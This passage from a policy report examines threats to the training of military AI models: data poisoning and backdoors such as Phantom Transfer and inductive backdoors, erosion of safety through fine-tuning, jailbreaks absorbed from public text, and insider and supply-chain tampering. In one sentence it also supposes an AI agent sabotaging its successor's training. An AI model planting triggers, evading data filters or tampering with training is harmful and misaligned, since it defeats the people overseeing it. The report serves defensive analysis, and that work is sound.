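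Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to transmit behaviour dependably. That is only partly reassuring for the Pentagon, because contractors often train adapters and may well deploy a model with the same opening instruction they used in training. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to be especially careful with training data written by the model they are training, which is one reason to record which model wrote each synthetic example.

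That precaution would not stop Phantom Transfer, an attack that works between unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues, who developed it from subliminal learning, gave each teacher model a hidden preference for one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The teachers wrote short answers to everyday requests, and the researchers deleted every answer that keyword patterns or an AI judge connected with the target. The remaining answers looked like a data set for teaching a model to be brief, but models trained on them still came to favour the target. Answers written by Google's Gemma-3 had this effect on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and, to varying degrees, on Llama and Qwen models.

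The researchers then screened the finished data again, giving an AI judge information that no real defender would have: how the attack worked, what its target was and which model had written the data. No filter caught more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, and the filters flagged clean data at similar rates. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country.

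| Target | 10 per cent of examples removed at random | After the fully informed AI judge | After another model reworded every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 per cent | 66 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Reagan | 80 per cent | 64 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Stalin | 33 per cent | 22 per cent | 8 per cent |
| United Kingdom | 50 per cent | 56 per cent | 44 per cent |

Rewording helped the most, but it did not stop the attack in any of the four cases. The team also trained a classifier on actual samples of the poison, which a real defender would not have. The classifier protected the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini against the Stalin data but failed in the other three cases.

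The attack requires poisoning a much larger share of the data than an ordinary backdoor does. Every example in these data sets was poisoned, and when the team diluted them, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker who slipped 90 such examples into a contractor's 5,000 would probably achieve very little. A version with a trigger, which made models favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, used data that was half poisoned.

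It is also unclear how much harm the method could do. It planted favourable attitudes in models trained to give short answers, but the researchers did not try it on coding or with reinforcement learning. They thought the examples looked harmless but did not formally test human reviewers.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Sometimes a reader can see what is odd about the data but would not guess how it will affect the model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as teaching material.

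A competent programmer would catch the flaws in this data, but might take them for a quality problem and expect nothing worse than a model that writes poor code. Context is harder to screen for. Insecure code changed the model's general behaviour, but not when it was presented as teaching material, so a filter that scored only the code would miss the context that made the difference.

Betley and colleagues went further in December 2025 with what they called inductive backdoors. The tank classifier's altered frames contained both the trigger (an orange square) and the behaviour (the wrong label). Banerjee and Aarne explain that with an inductive backdoor, neither has to appear in the training data, because the model arrives at both by generalising from that data. Other experiments in the same paper show how far models can generalise. One model trained on outdated bird names began to answer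 as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and another, trained on facts about Hitler, took on his persona.

Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. The tests by Draganov and colleagues are slightly more encouraging. When told what to look for, their AI judge caught every poisoned example in two data sets from the Betley paper, the one about Hitler and another about Israeli dishes. The word-frequency filter caught the Hitler data but completely missed the dishes. A reviewer who didn't know what to look for would have to work out how a list of dishes might affect a model.

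People seem to be bad at predicting how training data will change a model's behaviour. For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to produce 6,575 data sets of about 150 examples each. Many read like ordinary training data, yet each pushed a small model towards one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. Most of the sets (72 per cent) had the same effect on all five other models the team trained on them.

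Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read some of the sets and predicted one behaviour, from the list of eight, that each would cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many sets caused several of the behaviours. A leading AI model scored 86 per cent. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the AI model 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

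The participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each set and looked past the first ten examples in 35 per cent of trials, so people who read carefully for a month might do better. The side effects were also often weak, and some did not recur when the team trained on the same data again. Even so, when a human reader finds no problems in a fine-tuning set, that is weaker evidence than one would expect for a set small enough to read in full. An office that pays people to read all 5,000 examples should also have a strong AI model read them and ask it what a model might learn from the set as a whole.

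### Damage without an attacker

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent after one pass through Alpaca, and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent after one pass through Dolly. Llama-2's rate rose from under 1 per cent to 16.1 per cent with Alpaca and 12.1 per cent with Dolly. Training with larger steps or smaller batches generally did more damage.

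Specialised data has similar effects. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2 and Mistral models became less safe after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification and code. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeTune* that medical and legal data can do the same even when none of the examples is harmful, so that the model complies with requests it used to refuse. A contractor who tested only the new skill could miss the change.

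Leading developers can also miss problems in their training data. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a set of business-skill data used to train the model had made it less honest.

Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made three families of models less safe and one, UltraMedical, consistently safer. Mixing refusals of harmful requests into the training data reduces the loss of safety but doesn't eliminate it. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

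Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think refusal depends on a small part of the model's weights, which training on a new task overwrites. Seth and colleagues note that others dispute this because they found that changes to safety are hard to separate from changes to ability.

A programme office therefore cannot treat a drop in refusals after fine-tuning as evidence of an attack. In military work the drop may not even be a fault, since Anthropic deliberately made Claude Gov refuse less often when handling classified material. An investigator could train a second model by the same procedure on data the office trusts and see how much of the change appears there too. The ambiguity also makes an attack somewhat harder to detect. Qi and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately choose data that is harmless in itself but damages the model when used for training, leaving no poisoned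 example to find.

### Who can write to the data

If reading the data can't establish that it is safe, it matters more who could change it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend limiting the number of people who can modify a data set, requiring more than one of them to approve each change, keeping the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and logging every transformation. These controls don't rely on anyone recognising poisoned data, so they work equally well against crude and disguised backdoors. An accredited system can enforce controls of this kind.

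An accredited system's protections take effect only when the data enters the system, and the data may already be poisoned by then. For example, a logistics assistant might be trained on maintenance reports collected from hundreds of units over many years. A labelling company might have written the summaries of those reports, and a commercial model might have filled the gaps.

Control over writing therefore has to extend to the people and models that produced the data. The known attacks call for different precautions. An ordinary backdoor needs only a few dozen examples, so any one of 50 suppliers could plant it, and each additional supplier adds to the risk. Phantom Transfer needs a large share of the set, so it is mainly a danger when one supplier or one model writes most of the data, and dividing the work would weaken it. A reasonable compromise is to divide the work among a few vetted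 suppliers and then read all the data, because screening is most likely to catch the ordinary backdoors that a small supplier could plant. None of these experiments tested that combination.

An attacker could still compromise a model trained on clean data. Li and colleagues found that defences applied at one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another, and screening the data would not stop someone from altering an adapter after training.

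An office using existing data could import only the raw material and have cleared staff write new answers inside the accredited system, without seeing the original ones. In fine-tuning by examples, the model learns to produce the answers, so this gives the office control over the most dangerous part of each example. It would have defeated the attack on the tank classifier, because the 100 marked tanks would have received correct labels. It should also remove the basic form of Phantom Transfer, whose poison is in the answers. The time needed depends on the task. Relabelling 10,000 drone frames at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours, while rewriting 5,000 maintenance summaries at fifteen minutes each takes 1,250 hours, or about eight months of one person's time.

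## Who can reach a contractor's training pipeline

A fine-tuning job depends on people in several organisations, many of whom have no contract with the Pentagon. The contractor downloads another company's base model, buys or collects training data, and installs software that volunteers may maintain. It often rents computers that a cloud company's staff look after. Its own engineers run the training, and the software regularly saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, so the job can resume after a crash. The last checkpoint becomes the model the contractor delivers.

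The table shows who could tamper with the model at each point and how far an accredited system would stop them.

| Point of access | Who can reach it | What they could change | Effect of an accredited system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model download | The developer's staff, anyone who can write to the site hosting the files, and anyone whose web text went into pre-training | The whole model, or hidden behaviour within it | Narrows the route. Staff can confirm that the file is the developer's, but not that the developer's model is sound |
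| Data suppliers and labellers | Suppliers' employees and freelancers, and hackers who break into a supplier | Examples, labels and scores | Leaves it open unless the work moves inside the system |
| Training software | The maintainers of each package and of every package it relies on, and anyone who steals their passwords | Anything the training program can touch, including data and weights | Narrows it. Staff control which versions come in, but may import a bad one |
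| Cloud administration | The cloud company's engineers and subcontractors | Files, permissions and possibly logs | Narrows it. Fewer people have access, but somebody must still run the system |
| Write access for engineers | The contractor's training staff and any AI agents they use | Data, scoring programs, settings and weights | Narrows it. The log names each person, but they need this access for their work |
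| Stored checkpoints | Engineers, administrators and outsiders with stolen passwords | One set of weights for another | Closes it to most outsiders but only narrows it for insiders |
| Delivery of the weights | Everyone who transfers, stores or installs the files, in the company and in government | The finished weights or adapter | Leaves it open once the files are outside, unless the recipient checks a signed fingerprint |

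### Base models and public text

A contractor who downloads a base model relies on the hosting site to supply the right files. An attacker who can write to that site could replace them with a poisoned version. The contractor could detect the switch by comparing the download with the developer's own fingerprint of the file, as long as the attacker could not change the fingerprint too. This check would not reveal a backdoor that the developer had unknowingly trained into the model from poisoned web text.

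The best-known example of public text reaching a model this way is DeepSeek's R1. Pliny the Liberator had posted jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. In late January 2025, R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt mentioned Pliny's work and told the model to follow it. This worked without an internet connection, so R1 was not looking up the jailbreaks. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) conclude in *Poison in the Pipeline* that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's repository.

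They infer this from R1's behaviour and cite no records from DeepSeek. They also don't report trying the same prompt on a similar model trained without the repository. The prompt explicitly told R1 to free itself from its rules, so it might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. The training explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "successfully backdoored" suggests.

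It is also unclear whether anyone meant to attack R1. In a separate essay, Banerjee describes a similar case in which Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, dropped its safeguards when a user typed a short phrase containing Pliny's name. xAI had trained the model on posts from X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were common. Banerjee calls the result inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories. If R1 was the same sort of accident, it shows that public text can give a commercial model a working trigger, but not that an attacker can choose a behaviour in advance and get it into a particular model.

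A deliberate campaign by Russia's Pravda network appears to have achieved less. The network's roughly 150 websites have published millions of articles in a form designed for the programs that collect text for AI. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed how any model behaves. In one preliminary study, 5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the few that cited Pravda sites were nearly all about narrow topics with little reliable coverage. The researchers thought this shortage of better sources was a more convincing explanation for the results than manipulated training data.

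All of this happens before a defence contractor receives the base model, so moving the fine-tuning to an accredited system would have made no difference to R1 or Grok.

### Data firms and shared software

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, to the public site where programmers get Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. Their code searched each machine it ran on for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, then sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. The maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its own releases.

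Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, confirmed a breach and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the stolen material included its customers' data sets.

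Neither account reports that anyone altered training data. The attack took only two steps to spread from a free security scanner, through a software library, to a company that supplies data to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon has used. A thief who can copy a database with stolen credentials may also be able to edit it, depending on the permissions those credentials carry. An extortion group has little reason to make subtle edits, but a foreign intelligence service with the same credentials might make them.

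Although LiteLLM is not strictly training software, a contractor might install it so that a scoring program can call another model, or install it unknowingly because another package depends on it. Even a simple training program usually relies on dozens of packages, each with its own maintainers, and an altered package generally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it.

A contractor training on an isolated accredited system would probably have escaped this attack. Staff would have used older versions of the package they had already reviewed, and the malicious code would have had no internet connection to send passwords over. LiteLLM reports that customers running its official ready-made installation were unaffected because that installation used fixed versions of its dependencies.

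Both protections have limits. The altered versions were public for less than an hour, so delay alone was enough to avoid them. If an altered package went unnoticed for months, the contractor's staff might approve it and bring it in. And code written to alter weights would not need an outside connection, because the contractor would deliver the altered weights.

### Cloud administrators

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The work covered systems at IL4 and IL5, and the models on GenAI.mil now run at IL5. Pentagon rules required anyone handling data at these levels to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for the foreign engineers.

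An escort would meet an engineer by video call, hear a brief description of the job and paste the engineer's commands into the federal system. Many escorts could not judge what the commands did. One job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and listed a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as preferred. At one subcontractor, a team of about 50 handled hundreds of these sessions with China-based staff each month. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the arrangement, said escorts would have no idea if a script with an innocent name did something malicious.

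Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal process reviewed requests. A former vice president added that audit logs could reveal problems. Erickson thought the engineers could have disrupted only a limited range of systems. ProPublica did not find that any of them had carried out an attack, but reported that it would be difficult to know. The case doesn't establish that anyone in China altered a Pentagon system or could have reached the weights of a model stored on one.

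The Microsoft case is better evidence about accreditation. Microsoft's cloud had federal authorization throughout, yet John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Pentagon, said he had not known about the escorts and probably should have. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement. But a copy of its security plan that ProPublica later obtained did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China, so an authorizing official relying on that plan alone could not have weighed the risk.

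Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work in July, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemned the practice. In August, as ProPublica reported, Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". He said the programme had been designed to comply with contracting rules but had exposed the department to unacceptable risk.

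New cloud security rules followed in September. According to ProPublica, they bar staff from adversarial countries and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to. Cloud companies must also log the names of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin and the commands they ran. In December, Congress passed a law prohibiting anyone based in China or another adversarial country from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

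The September rules still allow engineers from other foreign countries to work under escort. Even a qualified escort may miss tampering with a model, because a command that replaces one weights file with another looks like ordinary file maintenance. The rules are nonetheless stricter than those that normally apply to a commercial cloud account. But they cover cloud services sold to the Pentagon, so a contractor who fine-tunes a model elsewhere and delivers only the weights may not benefit.

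### Engineers with write access

The clearest documented case of someone tampering with a training run comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company accuses a former doctoral intern, surnamed Tian, of altering code in June and July 2024 to disrupt a research project's model training. It says Tian was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. TechNode (2024) reported that ByteDance had dismissed Tian in August 2024 and was suing for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

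ByteDance said the interference had not affected its official projects. It also rejected rumours that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the South China Morning Post. The allegations come from one side in a lawsuit and describe disruption and wasted computing power, not a backdoor. If they are accurate, however, an intern with a workplace grievance interfered with training at a large AI company for two months. Someone planting a backdoor would try to keep the training running normally, which would make the interference harder to notice.

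A foreign government can also get its own people hired. The Justice Department's April 2026 announcement, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, describes how North Korean workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. Accomplices in the United States kept the companies' laptops in their homes and attached devices that let the workers operate them from abroad.

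One victim was a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone overseas used the scheme to access the contractor's laptop and take technical files, including some under arms-export controls. The Justice Department does not allege that anyone altered a model, and it presents the scheme mainly as a way to raise money for the North Korean government, which received more than $5 million from it. But a worker who can copy a contractor's files from abroad may also be able to edit its training data, if the job comes with that permission.

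An accredited system that staff can use only in person would defeat this scheme, because the employee would have to show up and pass an identity check. That restriction would not have stopped the ByteDance intern, who apparently had a genuine job and needed access to the code. Vetting may screen out an applicant with suspicious foreign contacts, but it can't predict which employees will later fall out with their managers.

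### Checkpoints and delivery

An attacker who can write to storage can copy the model, add a backdoor on their own machines and replace the original with the altered version, all without touching the training run. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap and consider it a serious concern because it makes every earlier check on the training data irrelevant. Adapters are especially quick to copy and replace.

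Crude damage to the weights is easier to notice. Banerjee and Aarne explain that setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, while adding random noise suddenly raises the model's error above that of earlier checkpoints. Banerjee doubts that busy developers always check for these signs. A competent swap would also avoid both, since the attacker could fine-tune the copy until it performed as well as the original.

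Fingerprints can reveal swapped weights once training has finished. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Repeating the run may not help, because two untampered runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights. Until training ends, the government therefore has to rely mainly on the people with write access and on the log of what they did.

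After delivery, staff who did not help train the model can access it. Someone installing it could swap the weights or change the standing instructions the model reads before each request. Banerjee and Aarne point out that those instructions could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model.

### Which attackers are most likely

In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states as the most likely to attack a model's integrity. States have large budgets, skilled teams and a record of sabotaging weapons programmes and industrial systems. They would also benefit from a military drone that fails to engage their forces. Banerjee and Aarne think the main restraint is the risk of being identified, which could damage diplomatic relations or provoke retaliation. If they are right, a reliable log of who changed what could deter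 a state even when it does not physically prevent the change.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. Employees already have access and know where the monitoring is weak, but they risk prison if caught, although the law is not fully settled. US economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main computer-crime statute covers an employee who corrupts a model through access the employer had granted. Insider and foreign-state threats also overlap, because a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit an engineer than to break into the network.

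Senior staff and junior engineers pose different risks. An executive may be able to override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence any review that follows. A junior engineer has less authority but works with the data and weights every day and attracts less attention.

In the same ranking, terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because their limited skills restrict them mainly to poisoning public data. Criminals rank low because ransomware and stolen data pay better. The last possible attacker is an AI agent with aims of its own, which might tamper with its successor's training. In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models probably could not do this but later ones might. A contractor who lets a coding agent edit training scripts gives it much the same access that an engineer has.

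The public record neither confirms nor contradicts this order. The accused in the ByteDance case is an insider, while the North Korean operation took data and money. Public cases probably overstate the share of attacks that come from insiders, because a company that catches an employee can go to court, while a state that succeeded would keep quiet.

The ranking does not list government insiders separately, and a requirement to use accredited systems could increase their number. If a training job moves from a contractor's machines to a government-run system, government administrators gain the access that the contractor's administrators lose. Programme staff may also supply the data, set the standard for grading the model's answers, or approve the finished weights. These people can also have grievances, and foreign intelligence services can recruit them.

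A senior official who wanted a military model to favour a political faction or obey a particular group could use the same powers over access and review that make company executives dangerous. Banerjee and Aarne define an attack on integrity as a secret or unauthorized change, so a secret change would count even if an official with the right authority ordered it. They also warn about "domestic capture" of the government's AI. When a contractor trains a model on its own machines, the government can at least test it as an outsider. If the same officials control both the training and the tests, the tests are no longer independent.

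### Whether a state would prefer to steal

No state is publicly known to have planted a backdoor in a fielded military model. Even writers who consider the danger urgent do not cite a case. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine*, Pleasants (2026), a US Army Reserve officer who specialises in technology and infrastructure, calls for better defences before an adversary "demonstrates the capability operationally".

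Sceptics can explain this without assuming that states have hidden their successes. Theft produces something useful as soon as a break-in works. A backdoor needs four more things to go right: the training has to instil the behaviour, the tests have to miss it, the military has to be using the model when it matters, and the trigger has to appear. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but if each of these had an independent 80 per cent chance, all four would happen about 41 per cent of the time. The backdoor would then have to be worth nearly two and a half times as much as the stolen data to justify the same break-in. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, it would have to be worth 16 times as much.

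The military's habit of changing models makes the third condition harder to meet. After the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude, an attacker who had spent a year getting a backdoor into the model would have lost most of the benefit, while stolen documents would have kept their value.

Banerjee is unsure how dangerous simple backdoors are. A coding model that inserts flaws whenever it recognises American software will do so often enough that someone will probably notice before release. Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor triggered only by one obscure phrase, but it affects only software that contains the phrase. An attacker who can insert the phrase into a target's software has already broken in and may not need the model's help. Banerjee suggests that a narrow backdoor could still help an attacker further weaken a few important systems that they had already penetrated.

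The trade-off is less severe for a model that watches a battlefield. An enemy can paint a mark on its own vehicles without access to any American network, and the mark need not appear in any test. The mark acts as the trigger when the drone's camera captures it. Stealing documents would not achieve the same result. Ordinary software intrusion might, but the attacker would have to reach the drone's systems at the right moment, when the drone may be offline.

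Pleasants replies more generally that poisoning is deniable, long-lasting and able to spread. A model that passes a defective part may appear to have made an ordinary mistake. A backdoor can lie unused for years, and one in a widely used base model could reach every application built on it. Pleasants compares this with Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit that spent months studying the control systems of Ukraine's power grid, then cut power in October 2022 to coincide with missile strikes.

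The comparison supports the claim that states will prepare for a long time to cause damage at a moment they choose. It is weaker evidence of their interest in poisoning models, since Sandworm attacked from inside the grid's control network. Pleasants also overstates how far a backdoor would spread, because later training weakens some backdoors and almost eliminates others.

Older sabotage operations are closer parallels. In Operation Merlin, the CIA gave Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon, hoping that its engineers would build from them. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Banerjee knows of few other public examples but suspects that the most successful operations stay secret. That is reasonable, but it means that a lack of known cases could never count as evidence against the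 theory.

Someone who has broken into a training system to copy its data may already have most of the access needed to change it, and the experiments on small models suggest that making the change need not take many resources. The bigger drawback for the attacker is the risk of discovery, since an altered file could expose a spy who might otherwise have gone on copying documents for years. A state might take that risk to corrupt a model that decides which vehicles a drone attacks, but it would have little reason to do so for an assistant that summarises maintenance reports.

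## Deciding which training jobs to cover, and at what cost

A rule that moves training onto accredited systems should cover a drone's targeting model before a maintenance assistant, because tampering with the drone model would do more harm. Existing security rules do not distinguish between training jobs by what the finished model will do. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), by a law firm that advises contractors, explains that the upper levels of CMMC apply to many AI development environments when the training data contains CUI.

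### Why data sensitivity is a poor test

If the requirement covered only training jobs that use controlled data, a contractor could collect 10,000 uncontrolled photographs of tanks from news sites and use any computer to train a model that picks targets for a drone. Another contractor would need a protected system to train a filing assistant on controlled maintenance reports.

Such a test would also give contractors an incentive to avoid the rule by training on public material, which is the material outsiders can most easily poison.

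Contractors have complained to the Pentagon that its offices mark CUI inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). If two offices label the same imagery differently, a rule based on CUI labels will cover one training job and miss an identical one.

### Three questions for each job

For this purpose, a job is any process that changes a model's weights, or produces an adapter, for military use. Adding documents to a retrieval library changes no weights, so it needs other controls. For each job, a programme office could answer three questions:

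1. How sensitive is the training data? Public material is low, CUI is moderate and classified material is high.
2. How much harm could an altered model do? The grade is low if people would catch bad answers at the cost of some wasted time. It is moderate if the model could disrupt an operation or leak data from a network. It is high if the model could help to get someone killed, disable a weapon or open a classified network to an enemy.
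3. Which stage of training is it, and how much computing will it take?

The job should move to an accredited system if either of the first two answers is graded moderate or high, so a low grade for data can't cancel a high grade for harm. The third answer determines whether the move is practical.

The two grades also need different protections. A targeting model trained on news photographs needs tight control over who can change its data, scoring programs and weights, but it doesn't need a secret network.

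A backdoor barely affects average accuracy, so the office should grade harm on the assumption that the attacker chooses when the model fails. The grade should be higher if the model acts without a person checking its output, or if an enemy can supply the trigger from outside, for example by painting a mark on a vehicle. A general assistant should get the grade of the most harmful use the office permits. If that use changes, the office should grade the model again.

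### Three invented jobs

The jobs in this table are invented.

| Job | Data | Harm if altered | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics assistant tuned on unclassified truck manuals | Low | Low, if mechanics check each answer against the manual | Fine-tuning an adapter | Stays on the contractor's machines, with a provenance record |
| Drone recognition model tuned on controlled imagery | Moderate | High | Fine-tuning all the weights | Moves to a system approved for CUI, with strict limits on write access |
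| Analysis model tuned on secret reports | High | Moderate, since analysts read the output but may not notice a slant | Fine-tuning an adapter | Stays in a facility approved for secret work, with added limits on write access |

The logistics assistant's result would change if the office later let it order parts by itself. An altered version could then send parts to the wrong units before anyone noticed. The harm grade would rise to moderate, and the contractor would have to retrain the assistant on an accredited system or get an exemption.

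Replacing the drone model's controlled imagery with public photographs would reduce the data grade to low. The job would still have to move to an accredited system because its harm grade would remain high, whereas a test of data sensitivity alone would have exempted it.

The rule would change the analysis model's training least, because the contractor must already use an approved facility to train on secret reports. It would add protection against someone in that facility who is allowed to read the reports but has no need to edit the training set.

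### How much computing each stage takes

The usual estimate of the number of training operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. For each fragment, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and calculating the corrections to the weights takes about four more.

Suppose the analysis model has 70 billion weights and trains on 100 million fragments, equivalent to about 150,000 reports of 500 words. That requires 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 4.2 × 10^19 operations. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 105,000 seconds, or about 29 hours. In practice a model this size doesn't fit in the memory of one Nvidia H100, a common training chip, so the contractor might spread the work over eight and finish in about four hours. At the $5.19 per chip-hour in AWS's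 *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, the job would cost about $150. (AWS is Amazon Web Services.)

The assumed speed, which *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) also uses, is about 40 per cent of the chip's theoretical peak. That is somewhat optimistic, since the research organisation Epoch AI assumes that training achieves 15 to 35 per cent. At those rates the job takes 34 to 79 chip-hours. Contractors also repeat runs. Three passes through the data and 20 trial runs would multiply the total by 60, to about 4,700 chip-hours and $24,500 at the slowest rate.

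Pre-training takes far more compute. A run of 10^26 operations would take 69 million chip-hours at the optimistic speed and cost about $360 million. That amount of compute is a reasonable upper figure for many leading models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than that, including reinforcement learning, according to company statements relayed on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

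Since June 2026, customers have been able to reserve training chips in GovCloud, AWS's separate regions for government and regulated industries. The largest reservation AWS (2026) describes is 64 eight-chip machines for six months, or about 2.2 million chip-hours. Training the analysis model, including trial runs, would use about 0.2 per cent of that. The pre-training run would need 31 such reservations, or about 15 if GovCloud's newer chips ran twice as fast.

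Fine-tuning on examples can move to accredited secure systems, but moving the pre-training of a leading model isn't realistic for now. Amazon has announced up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 1.3 gigawatts of added computing capacity for its government regions. Even with enough capacity, moving pre-training would still bring in poisoned web text with the rest of the training data, and a developer would have to rearrange its largest training run for one customer. For base models, it is more practical to require provenance records and testing.

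### Large reinforcement-learning runs

Reinforcement learning makes this division less clear because its scale varies so much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it is the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Military agents will therefore probably need a lot of it.

Some runs are small. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, about 17,200 for fine-tuning by examples, and 35,000 for further pre-training on an existing model. All three stages together would occupy the 512 chips of the largest GovCloud reservation for less than five days, though these figures leave out discarded runs. The fine-tuning figure is about 600 times larger than the 29-hour example, so fine-tuning can take much more computing than that example suggests.

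Other runs are much bigger. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for one model, with thousands of chips in a single run. That would buy about 500,000 chip-hours at AWS's H100 price, or 1.3 million at $2 an hour. Either amount would fit within one GovCloud reservation, but the work would take six weeks to three and a half months on 512 chips of similar speed.

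The hardest cases are runs that rival pre-training in compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the software company used more compute on its coding model after pre-training than had been used to pre-train the base model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor built the next version from Kimi K2.5, another developer's open model, through further pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning. A defence contractor could also train an open model this extensively.

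Cursor gives no total, but a hypothetical run of 10^25 operations would take 14 to 56 million chip-hours, or 6 to 25 of the largest GovCloud reservations. This estimate uses Epoch AI's assumption that reinforcement learning achieves only 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed, partly because the model spends so much time generating attempts.

Moving only part of such a run onto an accredited system would achieve little. In the larger MiMo run, generating attempts took 43.8 per cent of the computing, updating the weights took 43.5 per cent and grading took the rest. If a contractor updated the weights on an accredited system and did everything else outside it, anyone who could alter the attempts or their scores could still influence what the model learned, because the updates depend on both.

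The rule therefore needs a size limit for reinforcement learning, stated in chip-hours and revised as accredited capacity grows. Above the limit, the office could grant a written exemption for an individual model, on condition that the contractor restricts write access on its own machines and lets the government inspect the logs. An exemption would sacrifice significant protection, because the largest runs are likely to produce the most capable agents.

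### Chips, staff and months of waiting

Renting the chips is a small part of the cost. To reserve a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, AWS charges $12.87 an hour in GovCloud and $12.36 in its commercial US regions, a difference of about 4 per cent. The premium can be higher without a reservation. The price list ec2db shows an eight-chip H100 machine at $74.50 an hour in GovCloud and $60.54 in Virginia, 23 per cent more in GovCloud. Even that premium would add less than $6,000 to the $24,500 analysis job.

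Labour would cost about five times as much as the computing. Cleared staff would need 1,250 hours to rewrite 5,000 training answers, which comes to $125,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The true figure could be higher, since few people are likely to have both a security clearance and experience of training models.

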